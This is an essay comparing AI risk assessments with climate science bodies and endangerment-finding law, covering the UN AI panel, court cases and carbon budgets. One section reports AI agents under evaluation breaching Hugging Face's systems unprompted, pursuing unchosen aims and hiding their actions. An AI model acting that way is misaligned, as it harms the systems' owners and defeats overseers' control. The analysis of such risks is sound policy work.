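*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes how the safety report began. The British government set the procedures alone and gave the chair, Yoshua Bengio, full editorial control. Advisers from 30 countries, the EU and the UN could comment and record dissent. Ireland's adviser recorded dissent, calling the general tone of the interim version "excessively negative". The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. At a summit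 that month, Bengio named the rapid rise of autonomous agents as a key new risk, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026).

The UN panel worked even faster. Its members first met in March 2026 and published their report on 1 July, after meeting once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. They serve in their personal capacity and have promised not to take instructions from any government.

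Countries disagreed about that independence. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, developing countries wanted governments to have some say in how the panel ran and a larger part in nominating its experts, while richer countries strongly opposed giving governments any way to influence it. In the 1980s, by contrast, the United States insisted on giving governments a formal role in the IPCC, because some of its officials did not want to leave climate change to scientists.

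The two AI assessments are less independent of each other than they look. Bengio chairs the safety report and co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel's July report cites the safety report repeatedly, including as its source for the evidence dilemma. Most of the panel's members come from outside the group behind the safety report, but a government that finds the same warning in both documents should not count it as two separate opinions.

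Both bodies also depend on what companies choose to reveal, because neither can demand the developers' data. Much AI research appears without peer review, so the safety report judges sources by their originality, their influence and how openly they describe their methods. The glacier error passed through three publications before anyone checked where it came from, and a figure from a company's blog post can spread in the same way. A panel can guard against this by tracing each important number to whoever first measured it, but that takes time, and the safety report, which has 386 references, was produced in three months.

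### The vote on the UN panel, and its critics

In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2. Paraguay and the United States, which had asked for the recorded vote, voted against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian nominee's ties to state institutions, including a state-owned bank.

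The margin was wide, but the United States' objection matters more than its one vote in 121. The country is home to most of the leading AI developers and, by estimates that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites, has 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers.

Britain voted for the panel but asked its members to agree on and publish rules for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements. The founding resolution had not settled these rules. The Council on Foreign Relations explains that governments could not agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague text instead. The IPCC's procedures also developed over time, but its member governments were clearly responsible for writing them.

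The resolution's drafters also wanted to keep the panel independent of technology companies, yet four of its 40 members work mainly for large American technology firms. Excluding such people would deprive the panel of knowledge that few outsiders have, so a published rule on when members must stand aside would be better.

Other critics object to the substance. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) compares definitions of AI over seven years. In 2019 the OECD's definition referred to "human-defined objectives". Its 2023 revision dropped "human-defined", and the UN panel's definition describes systems that "perceive, learn and act", without mentioning objectives or designers. Such wording can end up in law, as when the EU's AI Act took most of its definition from the OECD's 2023 text. Salvaggio concedes that the panel's report elsewhere names decisions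 about design and deployment as the primary drivers of harm.

The Manushya Foundation, a campaign group, called the July report a "citation collage" and asked why something so well cited was so toothless. Part of the reason is that the panel's mandate tells it to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. The IPCC works under the same restriction but can still be useful to governments because it compares what different policies would achieve. The UN panel counted more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI but found little evidence of how well any of them work, so it cannot yet compare them in this way.

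Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration* argues that even deciding what counts as a risk or an opportunity is political. This is true of any assessment, and is one reason the IPCC asks governments to approve the outline before writing begins.

### What one incident can prove

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No person directed the individual steps. The UN panel published its first thematic brief about the incident on 21 September, about two months after it ended, which is less time than the IPCC would have needed to choose a report's authors.

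*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release for the brief, says the immediate lesson is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. The panel's more serious concern is that current training methods can give agents aims that nobody chose, and that such agents can hide what they do. It is still an open question whether today's safeguards would hold against more capable agents.

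The panel's summary of the brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, states that it does not estimate the probability or timing of a severe loss of control. The panel does not treat that uncertainty as evidence that people will stay in control. People were able to stop these agents, but this does not show that they could stop others.

This restraint is right, because one breach disproves the idea that such behaviour occurs only in laboratory demonstrations but does not show how often to expect another. If companies had run 1,000 comparable evaluations without another breach, the incident would suggest a rate of roughly one in 1,000, and if they had run a million, one in a million. Outsiders do not know which is closer, because no company has to publish the number. Bengio says this was not an isolated observation of misaligned goals, which strengthens the case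 that the cause is general but still gives no rate.

The press release is less carefully worded than the brief's summary. It adds that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", but one incident cannot support a claim about a whole industry. Journalists and ministers are more likely to read that sentence than the brief.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, reject the panel's framing. They argue that the agents did what their developer had built them to do, and that the panel presented a failure of corporate oversight as a puzzle about machines. The panel explains early in the brief that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour, but later writes that agents "willingly took the risk" of losing a reward for the benefit of other agents, which attributes a motive to them. Tucker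 and colleagues are right that this goes beyond the evidence, because an agent's written reasoning is output, and researchers do not know how faithfully it reflects the process that produced the behaviour.

Their remedy is to hold companies liable, which would not require settling whether AI might cause a catastrophe. Liability works well for damage that has already happened and that a company can pay for. The panel had pointed to the difficult cases, in which nobody can establish what caused the harm or the losses are too large for one firm to cover. The two explanations are also compatible, since a company can be careless with a system that behaves in ways nobody intended. A court would still need experts to say whether the company should have foreseen that behavior.

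The brief also has a weakness that is hard to avoid when working quickly. The panel relied on disclosures by the two companies and on an investigation by METR, and its thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports. It released this one as an "advance unedited version" and promised to post updates beside the earlier text. This is a reasonable substitute for a long review, provided somebody points out what changed.

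### Three designs for assessing AI

Pouget and colleagues doubted in 2024 that any single body could do everything governments want from an assessment. Including every government slows the work, and relying on peer-reviewed research leaves out the latest results. They therefore proposed two bodies. The UN would run a broad process like the IPCC's, in which governments help write reports over several years. A separate group of independent scientists would publish a narrower report on the risks of advanced AI at least once a year. The two would exchange findings under a formal agreement without having to wait for each other.

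They considered three hosts for the scientists' report. The OECD has the most experience with such reports, but China is not a member. The International Science Council, a federation of scientific bodies, is more inclusive and independent but has less secure funding. The network of government AI safety institutes has technical experts but represented only ten countries and the EU. For company data, they suggested trusted intermediaries that would collect developers' results and pass them on with commercial secrets removed. Such intermediaries could help more than a change of host if companies had a reason to supply accurate data.

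The UN created a panel of scientists whose findings do not need government approval, rather than following the plan. The panel resembles the UN's committee on atomic radiation, a model that Pouget and colleagues had considered but thought less suitable for AI. That committee works partly because radiation science changes slowly and it avoids economic questions. Pouget and colleagues had also warned that a purely scientific process at the UN might dilute the discussion of risk without gaining the legitimacy that government involvement brings. The world now has two quick assessments by scientists but no slower one that governments have agreed to line by line.

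Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, proposes a process that would instead leave governments out. He distinguishes between producing evidence, synthesising it and forming a consensus about what it means. He considers the International AI Safety Report the best synthesis available, but argues that no institution exists to form a consensus. He wants NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, to do this. More than 16,000 people attended in 2024, so it could draw on far more researchers than a panel of 40. As in the IPCC, participants would reach agreement through discussion rather than voting, and would record any remaining disagreements.

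NeurIPS would be a good place to settle narrow technical questions, such as whether a watermark on an AI-generated image survives editing. It is a weaker choice for questions about jobs or biological weapons, because most of its members are not experts on them. The conference also depends heavily on funding from AI companies. Bommasani thinks conflict-of-interest rules can manage this, as they do when the conference reviews papers. But a reviewer with a conflict can pass a paper to someone without one, which would be harder here because a large part of the field has a stake in how governments regulate AI. Governments could also ignore the result without embarrassment, since none would have agreed to it.

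Bommasani also warns that several bodies working in parallel can fragment a consensus, which is a reason not to divide the work. That reason is weaker for synthesis, where a second team can catch the first team's mistakes as long as it starts from different sources.

A full copy of the IPCC for AI would give governments the stake in the findings that both AI assessments lack, but it would be slow. If governments had started a six-year cycle when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the report would come out in late 2028. The IPCC finished its special report on 1.5°C in under three years, but even that is slow for AI. Requiring consensus would also let any determined government hold up a sentence. Saudi Arabia has used that power to protect its oil exports, and the United States and China would have similar reasons to use it, since companies there develop almost all the leading general-purpose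 models.

A partial copy looks more workable. Governments could approve the list of questions at the start and, every two or three years, a page or two of findings that had held up. Scientists would publish everything else without their approval. Before bargaining over rules, officials would then have agreed on a few facts, such as how far test results understate or overstate what AI does in real use. The United States would probably stay out at first, given its vote in February. In that case, the agreed findings would mainly commit the governments with the least control over the companies concerned.

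## The legal finding that a future danger justifies a rule

Officials need a law, not just an IPCC report, to restrict emissions. In the United States, the Clean Air Act gives them that power in two steps. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) first judges whether a pollutant from new vehicles contributes to air pollution "which may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". If the answer is yes, a decision known as an endangerment finding, the agency must limit that pollutant. The finding creates a duty to regulate based on projected harm, and anyone the rule affects can ask a court to review it.

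### From leaded petrol to "reasonably be anticipated"

The wording came from a dispute about lead in petrol. In 1973 the EPA ordered refiners to reduce the lead in stages, under a section of the Act that covered fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health. The Ethyl Corporation, which made the additive, argued that the agency first had to prove actual harm. A three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears most challenges to national regulations, struck the rule down. The full court reversed that decision five to four in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976).

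Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote for the majority that people can be in danger without ever suffering an injury. He treated danger as probability combined with severity, so the EPA could act on a small risk of great harm or a large risk of lesser harm. For example, a 1 percent chance of 10,000 deaths has the same expected toll as 100 certain deaths. Wright also allowed the agency to rely on "theoretical projections from imperfect data", provided its reasoning was rational.

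Ethyl also argued that lead from exhausts had to be dangerous by itself to justify a rule. The court disagreed because people also took in lead from food, water and paint. It was enough that exhausts added significantly to a dangerous total.

In 1977 Congress replaced the Act's various tests with "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger", and the House committee behind the change said it wanted to support the reasoning in *Ethyl*. Later measurements also supported the EPA's judgement. The average lead level in Americans' blood fell by more than a third between 1976 and 1980, as refiners used less lead.

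### Can an agency refuse to decide?

In 2003 the EPA rejected a petition to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. It argued that the Clean Air Act covered only local air pollution, and that regulating would be unwise anyway while the science was still developing. Massachusetts and other states sued, and in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) the Supreme Court ruled for them 5–4.

The Court held that greenhouse gases fit the Act's "sweeping" definition of an air pollutant. It also limited the EPA's grounds for not acting. *Eliminating the Foundation* (Kranz, Jenks and Dewey, 2026) explains that the agency could decline to act only if it found that the gases do not contribute to climate change, or if it reasonably explained why it could not or would not decide whether they do. Doubts about whether car standards were good policy were not a valid reason. If the science was too uncertain for a reasoned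 judgement, the EPA had to say so.

The EPA made its endangerment finding in December 2009, and it took effect the next month, according to Carbon Brief's *What does Trump's repeal of US 'endangerment finding' mean for climate action?*. The agency treated six gases as a single pollutant because they mix throughout the atmosphere. It concluded that their combined concentration endangered current and future generations, and that emissions from American vehicles contributed to that concentration. Those vehicles then produced about 23 percent of the country's greenhouse gases and 4 percent of the world's.

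The EPA did no climate research of its own for the endangerment finding and relied mainly on assessments by the IPCC, the US Global Change Research Program and the National Research Council, as Gallagher & Kennedy's *EPA Rescission of 2009 "Endangerment Finding" for Greenhouse Gas Emissions* notes. Industry groups and several states objected that it had delegated its judgement to outside bodies. In *Coalition for Responsible Regulation v. EPA* (2012), the D.C. Circuit replied that reviewing existing research is how science works, and that the agency did not have to "re-prove the existence of the atom". The agency also did not have to name a minimum level of risk. The challengers pointed to the IPCC's mistakes about Himalayan glaciers and the Netherlands, but did not show that these isolated errors undermined the finding.

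The 2012 ruling made assessment bodies far more powerful in practice. An agency with a few dozen climate specialists could use the work of thousands of scientists, and a challenger had to show that the whole body of evidence was unreliable. The Supreme Court declined to review this part of the decision.

### The attack on the science

President Trump ordered a review of the finding on his first day back in office in January 2025. That summer the EPA proposed to repeal it, arguing, among other things, that climate science was too unreliable to support it.

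The EPA based that argument largely on a draft report by the Climate Working Group, five outside scientists chosen by the Energy Department. Citing their work, the agency called many of the assumptions behind the 2009 finding "unduly pessimistic". The group's one good point was that researchers had overused the RCP8.5 scenario, but this did little to weaken the finding, which predated the scenario's publication.

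In September 2025 the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government, published their own review. They concluded that the 2009 finding was accurate and that the evidence for it had grown stronger since. Separately, 85 climate scientists wrote a detailed rebuttal of the working group's report.

Federal law requires advisory committees to hold open meetings, release their records and keep a fair balance of views. A federal court declared in January 2026 that the Energy Department had broken all three requirements in its handling of the working group, according to a timeline kept by Harvard EELP, an environmental law programme. The EPA had tried to replace an assessment process that involved years of open review with one that five people completed in a few months, and it had trouble defending the result.

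### The grounds finally given

The EPA announced the repeal on 12 February 2026, after receiving more than 570,000 public comments, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The agency cancelled the finding and every federal greenhouse gas standard for road vehicles, including those for cars already built. It dropped the argument about science. In its final rule, *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), the agency said that settling the scientific questions was "unnecessary and inappropriate", but added that it was not endorsing the old analysis.

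It relied on three other arguments:

- "Air pollution" in this part of the Act means pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure, so it does not cover global climate change.
- Under the Supreme Court's "major questions" doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it takes a step of vast economic and political importance, and Congress never gave it.
- Limits on American vehicles are futile because they would barely change the climate.

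The EPA made nearly the same argument about local pollution in 2003 and lost, which weakens the argument now. The agency now reads *Massachusetts* as a ruling about a definition elsewhere in the Act. But the Court held that the Act lets the EPA regulate greenhouse gases from new vehicles, and that holding is hard to read so narrowly.

The argument about major questions has more support. In 2014 the Supreme Court stopped the EPA from requiring permits for many smaller buildings because of their greenhouse gases, and in 2022 it rejected a plan to move electricity generation away from coal. Kranz and colleagues answer that in both cases the Court ruled on how the EPA regulated, and did not question whether greenhouse gases endanger people. In the 2014 case the Court even called the vehicle standards a "modest step". It could still decide that later standards, which pushed manufacturers towards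 electric cars, were not modest.

### Is a small contribution futile?

To support its futility argument, the EPA modelled what would happen if American vehicles stopped emitting greenhouse gases. It found that this would prevent 0.037°C of warming and 1.4 centimetres of sea-level rise by 2100. The EPA called these amounts trivial because both are within the margin of error for measuring global temperature and sea level.

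The EPA confuses an effect that is hard to measure with one that does not matter. A safety rule that saves 100 lives a year is worthwhile even though its effect will not show up in a national total of around three million deaths. The EPA's reasoning would also exempt almost every emitter. Fifty sources the size of the American vehicle fleet would together warm the world by 1.85°C, yet each would be exempt. The *Ethyl* court had rejected the same approach to lead, and the *Massachusetts* court wrote that agencies usually "whittle away" at large problems.

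The EPA is right that somebody should ask what a costly rule achieves, and it puts the savings from the repeal at more than $1.3 trillion. But under the Act as courts have read it, cost matters when the agency designs the standards, after it has decided whether the danger exists. The EPA now wants to consider cost and danger together. That would let an agency refuse to acknowledge a real danger because the remedy is expensive, and it would make it harder for the public to tell a scientific judgement from a political one.

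The futility argument also depends on a climate model. *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback* (Guillén and Chemnick, 2026) reports that the final repeal "didn't attack science". The agency declined to rule on whether climate science was reliable, but it still used a climate projection to show that its own standards were useless.

### The case in the D.C. Circuit

Seventeen health and environmental groups sued on 18 February 2026, the day the rule was published, and 24 states followed in March. Their first complaint, according to E&E News' *Endangerment finding takes effect, spotlight shifts to courts*, was that the EPA had based its futility argument on new modelling without letting the public comment on it. They asked the agency to reconsider and, in July, asked the court to pause the case for 30 days while the agency did so. In the blog post *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*,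 Menton (2026), who supports the repeal, calls the reason for the pause "beyond trivial" and accuses the challengers of stalling.

The complaint is serious, because an agency that relies on a projection should let critics examine its assumptions. But Menton has a point about tactics. Most of the challengers wanted a delay even though the repeal had been in force since April. A group of young people had instead asked the court to suspend the repeal.

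By 11 August, the docket in Climate Litigation Database's *American Public Health Association v. EPA* (2026) showed no ruling on either request. That month, *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), a post on Watts Up With That?, a blog hostile to climate regulation, complained that there was no timetable for arguing the main issues. The EPA has meanwhile kept repealing other climate rules. Law360's *EPA's Policy Repeals May Spell Exit From Climate Regulation* describes these repeals as preparation for the agency to stop regulating climate altogether, if the courts allow it.

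The challengers have the stronger case in the D.C. Circuit, which has to follow *Massachusetts*. But analysts quoted in Bloomberg Government's *EPA Endangerment Rollback Primed for Lengthy Legal Road Ahead* (2026) think the case will almost certainly reach the Supreme Court, which does not have to follow that decision. *From Massachusetts to Major Questions* points out that none of the five justices in the 2007 majority is still on the Court, while three of the four dissenters are.

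The repeal could last longer because the EPA based it on the wording of the law rather than on the science. If the EPA had won on the science, a later administration could have reviewed the same evidence and made a new finding. But in 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that a statute has a single best meaning and that judges decide what it is. If judges accept the EPA's reading, no future president can restore the finding unless Congress changes the law. The evidence for the finding withstood 17 years of challenges, but the repeal depends on the meaning of a few words that Congress wrote before most politicians had heard of global warming.

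### Europe's test for hypothetical risk

European Union law is clearer about the minimum evidence a rule requires. In 1998 the EU banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic farmers fed to healthy animals to make them grow faster. Officials feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass that resistance to bacteria in people, making a related human medicine less effective. The EU's scientific committee had advised that the evidence did not justify a ban. Pfizer, the manufacturer, challenged the ban in court.

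In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002) the EU's Court of First Instance upheld the ban and set out a test. A government may not act on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk", meaning scientifically unverified conjecture. It may act before the risk is fully demonstrated, provided the scientific data available at the time adequately support the risk. Officials must first obtain as thorough a risk assessment as they can from independent experts. They may reject the experts' conclusion, but only with reasons of comparable scientific quality.

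*Pfizer* fills a gap in *Ethyl* by requiring some evidence of a harm, however severe that harm would be. The test still leaves judges a lot of discretion, because it sets no numerical threshold for "adequately".

### Courts that ordered governments to do more

The American and EU cases asked whether a government may act on a projection. A separate group of climate cases asked whether it must.

The Dutch Supreme Court ruled in *Urgenda* (2019) that the Netherlands had to cut its emissions by at least 25 percent from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. Human rights law obliges states to protect people from a "real and immediate" risk to their lives, and the court held that a risk can be immediate even if the harm is decades away, as long as it directly threatens the people concerned. The 25 percent came from the IPCC's 2007 report, which gave a range of 25 to 40 percent for developed countries.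 That range depended on studies of how to share the work between rich and poor countries, so it contained a judgement about fairness as well as physics. The court justified using it by pointing out that governments had repeatedly endorsed it at climate conferences. It also rejected the argument that Dutch emissions were too small to matter.

In 2021, Germany's Constitutional Court used a carbon budget to review the country's climate law. A government advisory council had calculated from the IPCC's global figures that Germany could emit another 6.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2020. Under the law, Germany would have emitted most of that by 2030. People would then have had to give up a great deal of freedom very quickly, because almost everything they did still produced emissions. The court considered the budget too uncertain to prove that the 2030 target was unlawful, but good enough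 to show that the law pushed too much of the burden into the future. It ordered parliament to plan beyond 2030. This was a sensible use of an uncertain number, because the order did not depend on the exact figure.

In *KlimaSeniorinnen* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for an association of older Swiss women, who are especially likely to die in heatwaves. It relied on the IPCC's findings as evidence of both present and future harm, and faulted Switzerland partly for never calculating a national carbon budget. But it turned away four women who had sued as individuals, because they had not shown that climate change affected them severely enough. Both chambers of the Swiss parliament soon responded to the ruling by declaring that the country was already doing enough.

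The International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, gave a non-binding advisory opinion in July 2025. It treated the IPCC's reports as the best available science and held that states have a duty to prevent significant harm to the climate. A state that fails to take suitable action, for example by granting new licences for oil exploration, may be breaking international law.

These courts could rely on projections because governments had already approved the IPCC's summaries and made promises based on them. A judge asked to order stricter AI rules would have neither, because governments have not approved the findings of either international AI assessment and no treaty sets a target for AI risk comparable to a temperature limit.

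### How AI laws define the danger

When Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024, he agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He objected to a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", but did not explain what such an analysis would contain. A reasonable one would show how fast dangerous capabilities were growing, how far test results carried over to real attacks, and how wrong earlier forecasts had been. No court could ask Newsom whether the existing evidence already met that standard, because a governor, unlike the EPA in 2007, may refuse to regulate for almost any reason.

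A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve one of these:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
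- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be a serious crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- a model that escapes the control of its developer or user

SB 53's phrase "foreseeable and material" resembles the Clean Air Act's "reasonably be anticipated". But the Clean Air Act requires a public official to decide whether the danger exists, while SB 53 requires the developer to assess the risk and describe how it will manage it. In its findings, the legislature expresses only a concern that advanced systems could pose catastrophic risks. The single-incident rule also excludes harm that builds up gradually, such as a thousand frauds of $2 million each, even though together they would cost twice the law's threshold.

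New York's RAISE Act was stricter when legislators passed it in June 2025. It would have barred a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. To enforce that ban, a court would have had to decide whether a particular model was too dangerous to release. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December, after she and legislators agreed to remove the ban and bring the bill close to California's law.

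The EU's AI Act defines "systemic risk" as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that has a significant effect on the European market. That effect can come from a model's reach, or from "actual or reasonably foreseeable" harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk, and a warning from a panel of independent scientists can prompt it to do so. The developer can contest the designation with evidence, first before the Commission and then in the EU's courts.

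| Law | Who judges the danger | What a court could review |
|---|---|---|
| US Clean Air Act | The head of the EPA | Whether the evidence supports the finding |
| SB 53 (California) | The developer | Whether the developer published, reported and told the truth |
| RAISE Act (New York), as amended | The developer | Much the same as in California |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | Whether a model meets the criteria for systemic risk |

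Only the EU's law contains anything like an endangerment finding, and the resemblance is partial. The Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. A court can check whether a model is among the most advanced, but this does not establish that it is dangerous. If every leading model were harmless, the most advanced would still qualify. When they wrote the law, the legislators judged that the most capable models are risky, and the Commission only applies that judgement.

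American courts usually uphold an economic law if legislators could have had a rational reason for it, and the Supreme Court has said that "rational speculation" without evidence is enough. California therefore did not need an endangerment finding to pass SB 53. The state might need better evidence if a company argued that publishing a safety plan was compelled speech. In free speech cases, courts can require a government to show that the harms it describes are "real, not merely conjectural", a standard close to the *Pfizer* test.

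### Federal limits on state AI laws

State AI laws also face federal opposition. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. But that December, President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold federal broadband money from some states. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. The government has to persuade a court that the law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution, or persuade Congress to override it.

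Climate law shows why companies may come to regret a lack of federal regulation. In 2011 the Supreme Court blocked lawsuits that asked federal judges to limit power stations' emissions, because Congress had given that job to the EPA. If the EPA does not have that job, the reason for blocking the lawsuits weakens. Kranz and colleagues report that industry largely did not ask for the repeal, and that many companies warned it could lead to lawsuits and conflicting state rules. AI developers who want one national standard instead of 50 state standards have a similar interest in a federal agency with real authority. A federal ban on state rules with nothing to replace them would leave juries to decide questions of harm after the harm had happened.

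### What an AI endangerment finding would have to show

Suppose Congress gave an agency the power to restrict AI models that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or safety". A finding about biological weapons might read:

> General-purpose AI models that substantially help people without specialist training to make a biological weapon may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health. Models that pass the tests described in this finding contribute to that danger.

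The agency would have to support each part of it.

| What it must show | Greenhouse gases in 2009 | AI and biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| The harm is serious | Heat, floods and rising seas | An outbreak that could kill many people |
| A known mechanism leads to it | Physics, measurements and climate models | Trials in which novices attempt realistic laboratory work with and without the model |
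| The regulated source contributes | Vehicles emitted 4 percent of the world's greenhouse gases | The help a model adds to what search engines, textbooks and other models already provide |
| The risk is more than hypothetical | Decades of published assessments | Estimates of how many people would try and how many would succeed, with ranges and reasons |

The most common evidence today would probably fail the *Pfizer* test. A company may add safeguards because it cannot rule out that its model would help novices, but failing to rule something out is not scientific support for it. A controlled trial would be much stronger evidence if novices with the model completed far more of the work than novices without it. The estimate of how many people would try is likely to remain the weakest part. Under *Ethyl*, the agency could still act on a low estimate because the possible harm is so great.

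AI developers could argue more convincingly than the EPA can that a rule would be futile. Every tonne of carbon dioxide that a car does not emit reduces the total, but if ten AI models give attackers equally good help, restricting one hardly reduces the danger because attackers can use the other nine. If one of the ten is a foreign model whose weights anyone can download, even a rule covering all the domestic models might achieve little. The agency regulating AI should therefore make its finding about every model with the dangerous capability, as the EPA did when it combined six gases, and explain separately how much a domestic rule would reduce the risk. The finding would be strongest for a capability that only a few closed models have so far, since a rule could still keep most attackers from using it.

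Congress could prevent much of the litigation by writing the law more carefully than it wrote the Clean Air Act. It should state that the danger can be global and come from many sources together, and that cost matters only when the agency chooses a remedy. It should also name the outcomes it has in mind, such as mass-casualty weapons or the loss of human control over a system, so that nobody can later argue it never considered them. The agency would have to publish its models and test results before the comment period closed, and an independent panel would check any details too dangerous to release.

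## Turning a projection into a limit

An endangerment finding obliges an agency to set a limit but does not determine what the limit should be. Projected harm usually increases gradually, with no obvious cutoff, so somebody has to choose a number. Climate negotiators chose a maximum temperature, and scientists then calculated how much carbon dioxide the world could still emit. American agencies put a price on the damage from each tonne and compared it with the cost of cutting emissions. The temperature goal has lasted, while the American price changed under every president and then disappeared. Legislators writing AI rules have mostly set thresholds based on training compute.

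### Who chose 2°C?

The 1992 climate convention left governments to decide what counted as "dangerous" interference with the climate. The 2°C figure dates from the early 1990s. World leaders put it in the Copenhagen Accord of 2009, and the convention's members formally recognised it a year later. In *A scientific critique of the two-degree climate change target*, Knutti, Rogelj and colleagues call it "a political decision informed by science" and point out that no scientific assessment ever recommended it.

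Scientists could project the effects of each level of warming. Very hot days are about six times as common as in pre-industrial times at 1°C of warming, and more than 20 times as common at 2°C. The Greenland ice sheet is also more likely to disintegrate above 2°C. But these results don't establish that warming is safe up to 2°C and dangerous beyond it, and the cost of cutting emissions rises steeply as the target falls. Knutti and colleagues conclude that governments chose 2°C as a compromise between what they wanted and what they thought possible.

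Temperature was a good quantity to limit. It has been measured with thermometers for more than a century, scientists understand how people affect it, and most climate damage grows with it. Greenhouse gas concentrations are also easy to measure, but the planet would keep warming for decades after they stopped rising. Sea level responds even more slowly, over centuries. Temperature doesn't reflect some harms, such as ocean acidification.

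Small island states argued that limiting warming to 2°C would not protect them. Between 2013 and 2015, members of the UN climate convention (UNFCCC) questioned more than 70 experts about the goal. The UNFCCC's *Report on the structured expert dialogue on the 2013–2015 review* (2015) described the science on 1.5°C as "less robust", but found that some regions and ecosystems faced high risks even at that level. It advised governments to stay well below 2°C, treating it as a "defence line" rather than a guardrail "up to which all would be safe".

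That December, governments set two goals in the Paris Agreement. They promised to keep warming "well below 2°C" and to try to stop it at 1.5°C. They stressed the lower figure in later decisions, so the International Court of Justice held in its 2025 opinion that 1.5°C is now their "agreed primary temperature goal". The court also called it "scientifically based", which is fair if it isn't taken to mean that scientists chose it.

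### From degrees to tonnes

A temperature goal can be turned into a limit on carbon dioxide emissions because warming rises almost in a straight line with the total amount people have ever emitted. Each extra tonne traps slightly less heat than the one before, but the oceans and land also absorb a smaller share of emissions as the total grows, and the two effects roughly cancel. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) uses a slope of 0.45°C for every 1,000 billion tonnes.

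The amount the world can still emit before reaching a given temperature is its remaining carbon budget. In billions of tonnes of carbon dioxide:

budget = 1,000 × (limit − past warming − future warming from other causes) ÷ 0.45 − adjustments

People had caused 1.24°C of warming on average over 2016–2025. Forster and colleagues expect other gases and aerosols to add 0.10°C. For a limit of 1.5°C, that leaves 0.16°C for carbon dioxide, or about 360 billion tonnes counted from the middle of the decade. The world emitted 213 billion of those tonnes by the end of 2025, and thawing permafrost and similar processes take up another 7 billion. The rounded figures leave about 140 billion tonnes, and the unrounded ones leave 130 billion. (The IPCC's 1995 allowance of 630 billion tonnes counted only the carbon, and a tonne of carbon makes 3.67 tonnes of carbon dioxide.)

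The budget would last 3.1 years from January 2026 at 2025's rate of 42 billion tonnes a year. The Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026), published in November, gives a newer estimate of 150 billion tonnes and projects emissions of 43.3 billion tonnes for 2026. At that rate, the budget would last about three and a half years.

The newer figure is higher even though the world had emitted most of another year's carbon dioxide by then. Such differences are unsurprising because the remaining budget for 1.5°C is now a small difference between much larger quantities. If scientists revise past warming by 0.01°C, the budget changes by 22 billion tonnes, or half a year's emissions. The estimate by Forster and colleagues was also 130 billion tonnes a year earlier. According to Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026), it stayed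 the same because human-caused warming had risen less than expected. Researchers also revise emission records. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) reports that they raised their figures for past fossil emissions by about 0.3 billion tonnes a year, largely because they now think cement reabsorbs less carbon dioxide.

The budget also depends on how much risk governments accept. A budget of 130 billion tonnes gives an even chance of staying below 1.5°C, while an 83 percent chance requires a budget of only 30 billion, less than a year's emissions. Those odds cover only uncertainty about the slope. The budget could also be about 200 billion tonnes higher or lower, more than the budget itself, depending on how far countries cut methane and other pollutants.

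A regulator should therefore not treat the carbon budget as exact to the last few billion tonnes. But two of the method's results are robust. Warming will not stop until net carbon dioxide emissions reach zero, and each extra 0.1°C of permitted warming adds roughly 220 billion tonnes to the budget, or about five years of emissions at the current rate. Forster and colleagues expect human-caused warming to reach 1.5°C around 2030. If governments miss the 1.5°C goal, they can use the same calculation for 1.6°C or 1.7°C.

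### Dividing the budget

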